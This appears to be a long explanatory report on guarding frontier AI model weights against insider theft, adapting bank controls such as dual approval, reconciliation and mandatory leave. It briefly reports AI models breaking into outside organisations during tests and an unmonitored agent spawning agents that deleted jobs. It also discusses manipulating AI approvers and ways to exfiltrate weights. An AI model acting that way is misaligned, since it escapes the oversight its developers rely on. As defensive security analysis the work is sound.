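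An egress limit only slows a theft, so someone still has to notice the unusual traffic and block it. The limit also has to apply to the total data leaving the environment. Otherwise a thief can split the file among many connections, as a dishonest bank employee can split a theft into payments just below the approval threshold. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, though this makes the model somewhat worse. A network limit also doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

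The developer creates the largest gap because it has to send weights to new data centres. Each transfer needs an exception to the limit, and a thief who can request or forge one can copy the whole file at full speed. A second person's approval is probably more valuable for these exceptions than for most other requests.

Anthropic called its limits preliminary in May 2025. It hoped eventually to lower them until copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken into its systems. The February 2026 report claims only that the limits make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect.

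### Which insiders the standard covers

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect model weights against criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access.

An engineer counts as a sophisticated insider if they are allowed to file a request, regardless of skill. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the standard will stop employees who use the two-party rule in their daily work, although the rule may stop some of them. A bank with the same policy would promise protection against theft by everyone except the staff who can release payments.

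Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it announced the new protections. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition of its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, gives the reasons. The weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from tricking the model past its safeguards than from theft. The few employees able to steal the weights did not change that risk much. Anthropic's other main concern, AI systems sabotaging the company from within, generally did not depend on theft.

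This reasoning works if a thief keeps the weights private, but it is much weaker if the thief publishes or widely sells them, since one employee could then give many people an unguarded model.

The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders. One participant in an online debate about the policy pointed out that criminal groups typically break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If many technical employees fall outside the standard, it is hard to see how the company can be highly protected against criminals who take over their accounts. That depends on whether the second approver and the physical key would stop an intruder who controls one employee's computer. Anthropic has given reasons to expect that they would help.

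#### Cloud-provider staff

That debate began in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, in which it promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google ran Claude in their data centres, and Microsoft was about to. Habryka argued that an espionage team could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights from memory if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it. He put the chance of an attempt at about 6 percent over the following year, but the policy made no exception for attackers who were unlikely to try.

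Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including the cloud. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Anthropic's 2025 report likewise requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders.

Clinton later said the May 2025 change dealt with Habryka's concern. Another Anthropic employee agreed that the scenario was out of scope, and read "insider" as including people with authorised access at partner companies. Habryka objected that almost everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 he had assumed. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access.

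The Anthropic employee later clarified that he did not count someone who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights as a sophisticated insider. The standard therefore covered such people, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners.

The remaining disagreement was about hardware. Another participant described Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can read a customer's data, and quoted a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated such protections. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic itself described what data centres would need to resist such attackers.

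Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording, since few readers would guess that an "insider" might work for Amazon. His claim that Anthropic was breaking its policy is harder to accept, because it depends on how the partners protect their machines, which neither side could show publicly.

#### What the 2026 policy says

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 without settling the dispute. The risk report published with the new policy keeps the same definition of sophisticated insiders, which does not specify whether a partner's staff are included. The report also explains more plainly than before that such insiders are excluded because stopping them would take more security than the company had achieved.

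Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or replace them with measures at least as strong. Its stricter standards are recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could automate most AI research, it recommends that developers prevent even malicious employees with the highest level of access from causing a catastrophe. The restrictions would cover everyone, including the chief executive. Heartland's approvers needed the same protection against Shan Hanes, who was the bank's chief executive.

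Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone, because a developer that paused to meet them might fall behind less careful ones. For models at that level, its own plan includes ambitious security research and detailed logs of all critical AI development. It would use AI to search those logs for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. The company treats the goals in its separate safety roadmap as public targets on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments.

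According to the blogger's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 report, no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, can yet protect weights against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic also expects the task to get harder, because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways of getting unrestricted use of a model.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

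OpenAI described similar controls for its research systems in June 2024. More than one person had to approve access to storage containing sensitive weights, and the network allowed outgoing traffic only to approved destinations. A thief who took over an approved destination would still be restricted by a bandwidth limit like Anthropic's, which caps how much data can leave, so a developer has good reason to use both. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also made stronger security a condition of deploying models above set levels of dangerous capability.

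The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said less about individual controls. They recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind argued that one company's security does much less good if other developers do not match it.

### What outside standards ask for

RAND set out that scale in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker the developer should be able to stop:

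| Level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations |

RAND's SL3 covers threats from insiders, whereas Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 standard excludes any insider who can request access. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses RAND's scale for its industry recommendations, and suggests roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons. The policy adjusts this target according to who might attack. For instance, a developer would not need to treat a rival bound by a credible safety regime as a threat to its weights.

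The levels describe results, so a developer still has to choose its controls. One option is dual authorization, which requires two authorised people to approve chosen commands or actions. The US standards agency NIST includes it in its security catalogue, SP 800-53, and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Dual authorization is an optional addition to the catalogue's basic rule on access, and even the baseline for high-impact government systems omits it. A company can therefore follow SP 800-53, as Anthropic says its security programme does in part, without requiring two people to approve any action.

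California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. Developers choose their own controls, but they can be fined for making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework. A voluntary promise can therefore gain some legal force once a company includes it in the framework.

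The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow its safety and security chapter are expected to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. They are also expected to restrict access to unreleased weights and have their defences independently tested. As in bank supervision, the public rules mostly set the goals and leave companies to design the controls.

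### What outsiders have checked

Nearly everything known about these controls comes from the developers. Anthropic lists several security certifications, some of which required outside audits. These are evidence that it runs an organised security programme, but they cover much more than weights. Outside auditors also reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but a design review can't show whether employees follow the controls. The same report names reducing "exceptions and bypasses" as continuing work, so at that time some people or systems could still avoid some of the controls.

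Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls on model weights, including two-party approval and egress limits, but redacts its caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Withholding details that would help an attacker is sensible, but it means outsiders can't tell whether two-party approval is one of the controls with a known weakness.

Independent reviewers could read the caveats on the public's behalf. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and also omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. The trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review at other times. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

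In May 2025 Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models helping people make biological weapons. Until April 2026 those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught, so the logs did not show the failure. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

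That gap left a large part of Anthropic's traffic without a published safeguard for eleven months, though it did not involve weights and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. An outside examiner could have found it in an afternoon by sending a forbidden test request through each platform. An examiner could test a two-party rule in the same way, by trying to reach the weights without a second person's approval.

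## Designing multi-party authorization for model weights

A bank that required two signatures for every cash-machine withdrawal would exhaust its staff and stop few thefts. An AI developer has a similar problem, because its machines load model weights all day in ordinary operation. A second person's approval is most useful for the few actions that create a new copy, make an encrypted copy usable, or change who can do either. A design on banking lines could treat six actions like this:

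| Action | Closest banking control | Approval it should need |
|---|---|---|
| Export outside the developer's own systems | A very large wire transfer, which the bank can't recall | A security executive and a second executive from outside research, then a day's delay |
| Copy to a new cluster | Moving cash between vaults under joint custody | A security executive and an infrastructure engineer who did not make the request |
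| Release of a decryption key | Opening a vault that needs two keys | Automatic for a setup that two people have already approved; two new approvals for any other |
| Change to serving code | Maker-checker approval of a stored payment template | A reviewer who did not write the change, and a security reviewer if the code can read weights |
| New access grant | Adding a user to the wire system | The employee's manager and a security approver, with an expiry date |
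| Emergency access | A documented exception that auditors review | One on-call approver, no power to export, and an outside review by the next working day |

RAND recommends something close to the first two rows of the table at SL3, its security level for stopping criminal groups and insiders. Several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights, even one for the developer's own new data centre. The developer must also fix the number of copies in advance. The table adds a one-day delay for exports because a developer can wipe a copy on its own cluster but can't recall one it has sent to somebody else.

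Serving code is the software that loads the weights and answers customers. Someone who can change it could make it slowly leak the weights in ordinary answers, or load a different model. To guard against attackers who swap in a tampered model, *AI Integrity* (2026) calls for multi-party authorization before a model goes into production and an independent check that the running model matches the approved version. Staff can check for a match by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes.

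### Requester, approver, key holder and log keeper

Suppose an engineer is opening a cluster in a new data centre and needs a copy of a model there. She files a request that names the model, the destination and the reason. Two approvers review and approve it. The key holder, which controls the decryption keys, verifies both approvals and releases a key to the new machines. The log keeper records every step.

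These roles roughly match a bank's separation of authority, custody and records. Someone who runs the key service and also approves requests could release a key to himself, and someone who files requests and also controls the log could erase the record of his own requests. RAND asks for logs that staff can add to but not edit, and at SL4 it also asks that hardware protect them.

The roles of requester and approver can be separated dynamically, as with Sandhu's vouchers, so an engineer may request a copy on Monday and approve a colleague's request on Tuesday. The people who administer the key service and the log should neither request nor approve copies, because their access lasts for years and affects every request.

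The key holder can be a machine. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a small-scale arrangement for a LoRA adapter, a set of extra weights that customises a larger public model. The processor signs a statement of what software it is running, called an attestation, and the adapter's owner verifies it before sending the decryption key. The owner has to approve the whole service, including the public model and its settings, because the result depends on more than the private weights.

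A developer could use the same principle to avoid thousands of routine approvals. Two people would approve one exact setup, and any machine that proved it was running that setup could get the key automatically. If someone changed a line of the serving code, the proof would fail until two people approved the new version.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes going further with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computation inside itself, and offer other machines only a very limited set of functions. If it worked as intended, even its administrators couldn't read the weights. The developer would still need approvals for loading weights into new modules and for any copies it kept elsewhere.

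### What Google's systems enforce

Google has published descriptions of two controls that an AI developer could adapt. One is multi-party authorization. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, says it protects against an employee acting alone and against an attacker who controls one workstation. Its weakness in a large company is that all the approvers tend to use the same centrally managed type of computer, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several.

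For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that the person making a request confirm it on a separate, hardened phone that displays the request. This protects against an attacker who has taken over many workstations, but not against a dishonest employee, who would confirm the request. They recommend also requiring a second person's approval, which can come through an ordinary web page. For weights, it would be safer for the approver to use a hardened phone too, since an intruder could otherwise make the request look harmless on the approver's computer.

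The other control, which Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes as of May 2024, applies to code. Borg is the system that runs Google's software across its data centres. By default, the process has four main steps:

- An engineer other than the author approves the change.
- An isolated system builds the program and signs a record of the source code that went into it.
- Borg compares that record with the service's policy, and refuses to start the program if it does not comply.
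- At least once a day, a further check looks for running programs that no longer comply.

A program gets the credentials to reach other services only after it passes the check, so an engineer can't get one version approved and run another. Settings and changes to the policy go through the same review, which makes it harder for someone to weaken the policy, act, and then restore it.

Google designed this to protect user data, but it would also suit model weights. It ensures that code is reviewed and that the reviewed code is what runs, but it can't ensure that the reviewer understood the code.

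Google also makes an exception for work that it says does not lend itself to human review before every run, notably the iterative development of machine-learning code. It uses other controls for this work but does not name them. At an AI developer, this exception could cover many of the people who work closest to the weights.

One option RAND offers for such work is to let researchers run whatever code they like in an environment that limits what comes out. In its example, each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month, so one person would need about 83 years to remove a 1-terabyte model. But 50 people using their full quotas could do it in 20 months, so the developer also needs a limit on the total.

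### Who should approve, and who can refuse

A researcher's teammates can best judge whether an experiment needs access to weights, but they may also want the experiment to finish. Barrett and colleagues describe the same tension in choosing an auditor, who needs enough context to understand an action but must be independent enough to judge it.

A developer can split approval between two people. A teammate or manager confirms that the work needs the access, and a security approver from outside the research organisation checks the destination, the amount of data and the expiry date. Exports, new copies, new access grants and new setups for key release should all require outside approval. Ordinary code reviews can stay within the team if the code cannot reach the weights.

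Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having independent staff audit a share of approvals. Both measures help when the company can revoke the access, but they come too late if the requester has already copied the weights.

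RAND's requirement for an executive's approval does not solve this problem, since an executive may be the person making the request. At SL4, RAND adds that the security team should have the power to refuse to compromise on security for other stakeholders. A more specific rule would bar people from approving a request from anyone who can dismiss them or set their pay. This would disqualify nearly every employee from approving a chief executive's request.

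The simplest solution is to bar the chief executive from requesting weights, since the job does not require handling the file. An executive could still order an engineer to make the request, as Shan Hanes had his staff send wires at Heartland. The engineer should therefore have to state on the request form whom they are acting for. If that person is a senior executive, the request should go to an approver whom the board appoints and only the board can remove, such as an outside director. An engineer under pressure might lie on the form, but would then be taking a personal risk for the executive.

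### How many approvers to have

Suppose that each of N approvers has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised. A compromised approver may be dishonest, under threat, or unaware that an intruder controls his account. The chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

and the chance that at least two are is

1 − 0.99ᴺ − N × 0.01 × 0.99ᴺ⁻¹

The last column below shows how a small pool of approvers reduces availability if each approver is reachable 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, and each request needs two approvers.

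| Approvers | At least one compromised | At least two compromised | Fewer than two reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 52.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 14.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% | Almost never |

If the requester is the thief and needs only one approval, the first percentage applies. If the rule requires two approvals, the thief needs two compromised approvers. Going from 10 approvers to 50 makes it about 21 times as likely that the pool contains two, because the number of possible pairs grows from 45 to 1,225.

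The two compromised people don't have to cooperate or even know each other. One intruder may have taken over both accounts, or bribed one employee and hacked another's account. Unlike a bank clerk looking for an accomplice, an intruder with two stolen accounts doesn't have to approach anyone who might report him.

Assigning approvers at random helps because any single request has a 1 percent chance of reaching a compromised approver, whatever the size of the pool. But a thief who can withdraw and refile a request will eventually reach a compromised approver if the pool contains one, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. The system should send a repeated request back to the original approver.

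Limiting the number of people who can make requests also reduces the risk. At SL3, RAND would allow at most 20 people to copy weights. With 20 possible requesters and a separate pool of 10 approvers, the chance that each group contains at least one compromised person is 1.7 percent. With 100 requesters, it is 6.1 percent. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

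Independence is the weakest assumption in this model. If there is also a 1 percent chance that an attacker takes over every approver's computer at once, the chance of at least two compromised approvers in a pool of 10 rises from 0.4 to 1.4 percent. Halving the pool to 5 reduces it only to 1.1 percent, so by that point the developer would gain more from giving approvers separate hardened devices.

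Dividing the pool of approvers can also improve security. If a request needs one of five security approvers and one of five infrastructure approvers, the chance that both groups contain a compromised person is 0.24 percent, compared with 0.43 percent that a single pool of ten contains at least two. But both groups must then have someone reachable. On the same 30 percent assumption, a request can't get both approvals 31 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the single pool.

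A rota reduces most of these delays. With ten approvers and two on call at any time, each person is on call one week in five. With only five approvers, each would be on call two weeks in five, which is a lot to ask of people who also have other work. About ten approvers therefore seems a reasonable starting point, though the right number depends on how often requests arrive at night.

### What the approver sees

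An approver can properly check an engineer's request to copy one named model to one named cluster, but not a request for administrator rights to the storage system for the afternoon. Barrett and colleagues make the same argument for approving specific actions, and add that a record of a long interactive session is hard to audit even when it is complete. They prefer a justification that software can check, such as the number of an open support ticket, to a sentence of free text.

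To stop an attacker from deceiving approvers as Bybit's signers were deceived, the approver's device should build its display from the exact instruction that the key holder will carry out, and ignore the requester's summary. The approver then signs that instruction, and the key holder refuses to act on any other. For the new cluster, the screen might show:

- the model's name and the size of the file;
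- the destination, and which company controls the building;
- the number of copies that already exist;
- the time at which the permission ends;
- a warning if the action would change who can approve later requests.

Time limits on access reduce the number of accounts worth stealing. If 20 engineers have standing access, an intruder can use any of their accounts at any time. If each engineer instead gets access for four hours a week, on average fewer than one of them has access at any moment. An intruder who steals an account will then usually have to request access and get an approver to grant it.

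Each approval should cap the amount of data copied as well as the time allowed, because four hours at 10 gigabits per second is enough to copy a two-terabyte model nine times.

### Emergency access

When an approval system fails, it can lock out the people who need to repair it. "Breakglass" access lets them bypass the system in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting this access to the team responsible for keeping the service running and, in some cases, allowing it only from certain physically secured rooms. They also recommend monitoring every use and testing the access regularly.

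Google's code controls also have an emergency override, which lets an engineer run unreviewed code after giving a reason. The system saves a reference to the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google says its first priority in an outage is to restore the service as quickly as possible.

That priority is harder to justify for weights. Staff can undo a bad software change after a review the next morning, but they can't retrieve a stolen model. RAND also warns that attackers may disrupt an important service, hoping that staff will bypass the defences in their hurry to fix it.

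An emergency in a customer-facing service rarely requires anyone to export the weights. Engineers mostly need to restart machines or restore an earlier, approved version of the code. The emergency procedure can allow those actions while still blocking exports and new access grants. If a whole data centre fails, the developer can switch to a spare copy of the weights that it approved in advance.

If only one on-call approver is reachable, one approval could be enough for these limited repairs. If no approver is reachable, the engineer could proceed alone for an hour while the system alerts the security team. Someone from outside the engineer's team should then review what happened by the next working day. Barrett and colleagues also favour team reviews, because teammates can notice when someone keeps using emergency access for a resource he doesn't need. Frequent legitimate use suggests that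 the normal tools lack a function, which the developer should add before emergency access becomes routine.

RAND puts security well ahead of availability at SL5, its highest security level. Staff could not connect outside equipment to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. They also could not recover a lost decryption key, so the developer could permanently lose access to a copy of the weights. A company could accept that risk more easily for a backup than for the model its customers are using.

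### When AI agents make most of the requests

A small pool of approvers works only if requests are fairly rare. Suppose two on-call approvers can each spend three hours a day on requests, and a proper check takes five minutes. Together they can check 72 requests a day, which is enough if 60 arrive. If AI agents doing engineering work raise the number to 300, the approvers can properly check only 24 percent of them. A bad request that looks like the others then has a 76 percent chance of not being properly checked, unless the approvers hold the requests they don't have time to check.

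Software companies already have this problem with code review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

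By the end, the company had labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
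| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. With more pull requests to review, reviewers probably gave each one less attention, although a silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, since some changes need no comment.

Quality did not visibly decline. The company reversed about the same share of changes as before, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues caution that these measures can miss defects and long-term problems, and that they studied only one company. The measures are even less informative about security, because engineers reverse changes that break something, and a competent thief would write code that leaks the weights without breaking anything.

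In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that larger and more numerous AI-assisted changes can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers also said that AI helped them understand changes and decide where to focus. The paper quotes instructions that the company StrongDM gave its coding agents, which forbid humans from reviewing the code. That might be acceptable for code with no access to anything valuable, but it would remove the control for code that can read weights.

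He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer examine. For weights, the developer can decide based on what an action can do. Agents could restart machines or run approved evaluations under fixed rules without human approval, but could not request exports or new access grants. If only 20 of the 300 daily requests then needed a person, the two approvers could spend 18 minutes on each.

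Agents also create a loophole in the two-person rule. If an engineer tells an agent to file a request and then approves it, the log shows two names but only one person took part. The system should record who is responsible for each agent and treat that person as the requester. An engineer's agents should not be able to approve one another's requests either.

### Could an AI system be the second party?

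An AI approver could read every line of every request at any hour and compare each request with thousands of earlier ones. It also would not depend financially on the requester. Adding an AI review to the human approvals would probably catch some mistakes that tired people miss.

Letting an AI model replace one of the humans is much riskier. If the same model writes the request and reviews it, it is likely to make the same mistakes both times, so the second check adds less than it appears to. A requester might also manipulate the reviewer by hiding instructions in the justification. RAND cites a maths application built on GPT-3, where an attacker's prompts made the model write code that gave access to the application's private settings.

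If an AI system serves as an approver, anyone who can edit its instructions also controls its approvals, so an administrator might effectively act as the second approver. Multi-party authorization deters employees partly because they risk disciplinary action, a threat that has little effect on software. A developer that worries about its AI systems acting against it should also not let one of them approve the copying of its own weights.

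A sensible compromise is to let an AI system block a request or refer it to a person, but never count its approval towards those that an irreversible action needs. A thief who manipulated the AI would then still have to get past the human approvers. The AI would wrongly block some requests. If it blocked 2 percent of 60 legitimate requests a day, someone would have to sort out about one a day. That person should not be the requester, who could otherwise override the AI even when it was right.

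## Reconciliation, leave and rotation for staff with weight access

Approval rules can fail, so an AI developer may also want reconciliation and mandatory leave, which banks use to detect fraud, although copying a file leaves different evidence from stealing money.

### How stolen weights differ from stolen money

Money that leaves a bank reduces a balance, and an honest reconciliation will find the gap. Copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, so a developer has to look for traces of the copying instead. The closest banking case is Punjab National Bank, whose unrecorded guarantees did not reduce its cash balance.

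An unauthorised copy of a model also has no counterparty. At Allfirst, calls to a few Asian banks were enough to show that Rusnak's options were false, but a developer has nobody it can call to find out how many copies of its model exist.

Banks sometimes recover stolen money, as Bangladesh Bank did when a Sri Lankan bank returned $20 million. But recovering stolen model weights achieves little, because the thief may have made more copies. RAND warns that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the weights. Detection is therefore most useful before the weights have been fully copied.

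Interrupting a theft partway helps a developer more than it helps a bank, because half of a model is worth much less than half of the whole. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) make this assumption when they model such thefts in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. A developer that interrupts a theft at 90 percent may prevent most of the harm, whereas a bank would have lost 90 percent of the money.

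### Reconciling the copies

Reconciliation needs an inventory of every authorised copy of the weights. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU's code of practice asks for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store an unreleased model's weights. The European Commission says this part of the code applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. For reconciliation, each entry should also state who approved the copy and when it must be deleted.

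A team that neither copies weights nor runs the logs would then compare the inventory with three other records:

| Record | Difference to explain | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file as large as a model, in a place missing from the inventory | A training program saved a backup automatically. |
| Key use | A machine decrypted weights without an approved copy to load | An engineer replaced a failed server in a hurry. |
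| Network | More data left than customers' answers and approved transfers explain | Software resent data after errors. |

Forgotten backups are a risk even when staff made them in good faith. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists exploiting extra, less secure copies of a model as one way to steal it. It estimates a 40 to 60 percent chance that this route would help the most capable criminal groups or insiders, assuming the target is a technology company with only ordinary defences.

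The team can't rely on hashes to find copies, because a thief can change a file's hash by changing one number in the file. It should also search for large files of any kind and check which programs have read the original. To test the team, a developer could hide a dummy file of the right size in an unlisted location and time how long the team takes to find it.

A developer that rents its computers may also have an outside record of outgoing data, because cloud providers commonly meter it and charge for it. The team can compare the provider's figures with the developer's own network logs, much as a bank compares a broker's statement with its ledger. Developers that run their own data centres need another source, such as their internet provider.

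#### Outgoing data as margin payments

Barings' managers in London could have exposed Leeson by matching each margin request to a known position. A developer can similarly match outgoing data to the answers its service sent. In the earlier example of an egress limit, a service sent a million answers an hour, or 96 gigabytes a day. If the network equipment counts 106 gigabytes leaving, the extra 10 gigabytes on any one day might be resent data or the addressing information attached to each message.

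If the team writes off an unexplained difference of 10 GB every day, a terabyte can leave in 100 days without any day looking worse than the last. The team should carry the unexplained total forward until someone finds the cause. At Barings, the growing unreconciled total was a much better warning than any single payment.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a stricter "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every message leaving the servers must match an incoming request. This resembles matching payments to customers' instructions and has a similar weakness, since a thief could open customer accounts, ask ordinary questions and hide pieces of the weights in the answers. The paper therefore combines the rule with identity checks on customers and tests of whether the model would have produced each answer.

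Such tests can greatly slow a theft. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes one that a developer can apply after every answer while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. Some simulated attackers who knew the random numbers behind the model's word choices still escaped detection for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token (a word or part of one).

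Suppose a thief could send 0.03 bits of stolen data per token and controlled every answer from a service that produces a million an hour, each 1,000 tokens long. Sending a terabyte would take about 30 years, but a 256-bit decryption key would fit in nine answers. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key to use it, so a developer has to compare key-use logs as well as watch the volume of data.

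These records are useful only if someone examines them. In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. The first incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, until the company reviewed its transcripts. In a letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar put the number of test runs reviewed at 141,006 and asked whether the three known incidents were the only ones.

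### Testing block leave

Block leave works best against frauds that need regular attention, which weight theft may not. Transferring a terabyte of weights at 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. An employee could copy them on Monday morning and start a holiday that afternoon, with no false entries to maintain and nothing for a replacement to discover in the daily work.

An egress limit can make the theft slow enough for leave to interrupt it. If the thief can send only 10 gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte takes 100 days, and a two-week absence with access suspended may fall within that period. But annual leave leaves 351 days of access between absences, so a theft that starts on a random one of those days has about a 28 percent chance of running into the next leave. An employee who knows the dates can start right after returning and finish about eight months before the next leave.

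Surprise leave prevents that planning but doesn't much improve the odds of interrupting the theft. To guarantee an interruption with one absence a year, the developer would have to limit the thief to less than about 2.8 gigabytes a day. At 10 gigabytes a day, four evenly spaced absences a year would also guarantee an interruption, because they leave gaps of only 77 days.

Compression weakens the argument further. Brown, Rivera and colleagues shrank a small model about 16-fold, and after some retraining it lost only 1.6 percent of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. Their measurements suggest that larger models may shrink even more, but they did not show that a frontier model would still work well afterwards. If it did, the times would be:

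| Data the thief can send | One terabyte | The same file, 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 6 days |
| 2.8 gigabytes a day | About a year | 22 days |
| 0.17 gigabytes a day | 16 years | About a year |

Developers often run models that are already compressed two- or fourfold, so a thief might gain less than this. Even so, a limit strict enough for annual leave to interrupt every theft looks impractical. In the example, 0.17 gigabytes is less than 0.2 percent of the data customers legitimately receive each day.

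Slowing a theft helps other controls more than it helps mandatory leave. In Brown and colleagues' simple model, the developer has the same chance p of detecting the thief each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1 percent, a 100-day theft succeeds 37 percent of the time and a six-day theft 94 percent.

#### Noticing the interruption

If nobody notices anything while the employee is away, a two-week leave only delays a theft, because the employee can resume it afterwards. The reconciliation team should therefore compare outgoing data before and during each leave.

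Suppose ordinary daily traffic has a standard deviation of about 10 gigabytes and varies independently from day to day. The difference between two 14-day averages then has a standard error of 10 × √(2/14), or 3.8 gigabytes. If a theft of 10 gigabytes a day stops when the employee goes on leave, the drop is about 2.6 times that error and deserves investigation. The comparison is less useful if customer traffic is growing quickly, and it doesn't work if the thief has hidden the data inside normal answers.

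Mandatory leave also fails if the theft continues without the employee. Suspending a login does not stop a program that runs under another account, and it may not stop the employee's AI agents, which could carry on much as Rusnak kept trading from his computer on holiday. The Federal Reserve tells banks' auditors to watch for electronic access and other ways around a required absence. At an AI developer, auditors should check that every program and agent the absent employee controlled has either been taken over by the replacement or stopped.

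### What else an absence could reveal

A theft that takes minutes may need weeks of preparation. An employee might create a spare account, get an exception to the egress limit, or set up storage that the monitoring doesn't cover. A replacement might find these before any weights are stolen, but only if the handover includes a list of accounts, exceptions and scheduled jobs to compare with what is in place.

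*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that shows how such activity can escape notice. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that were not monitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed the deletion. Anthropic believes it was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

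Leave would have been a poor way to catch that incident, which could have begun and ended between two absences. It is better suited to catching ongoing activity, such as a job that runs every night without an owner. The replacement may also find a procedure that only the absent person understands. This usually results from haste rather than theft, but nobody else can tell whether the procedure is doing something it shouldn't.

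Leave also makes stolen credentials easier to detect. An intruder using an engineer's account can normally hide among the engineer's own activity. During leave, the engineer has no reason to log in, so every login attempt warrants an immediate call to the engineer. The system should therefore record failed attempts and send alerts about them, instead of just rejecting them.

### Rotation when few people have the skills

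Engineers who handle weights are harder to rotate than settlement clerks. Few engineers know how to load a very large model across thousands of processors, and training more of them to do it gives more people access to the weights.

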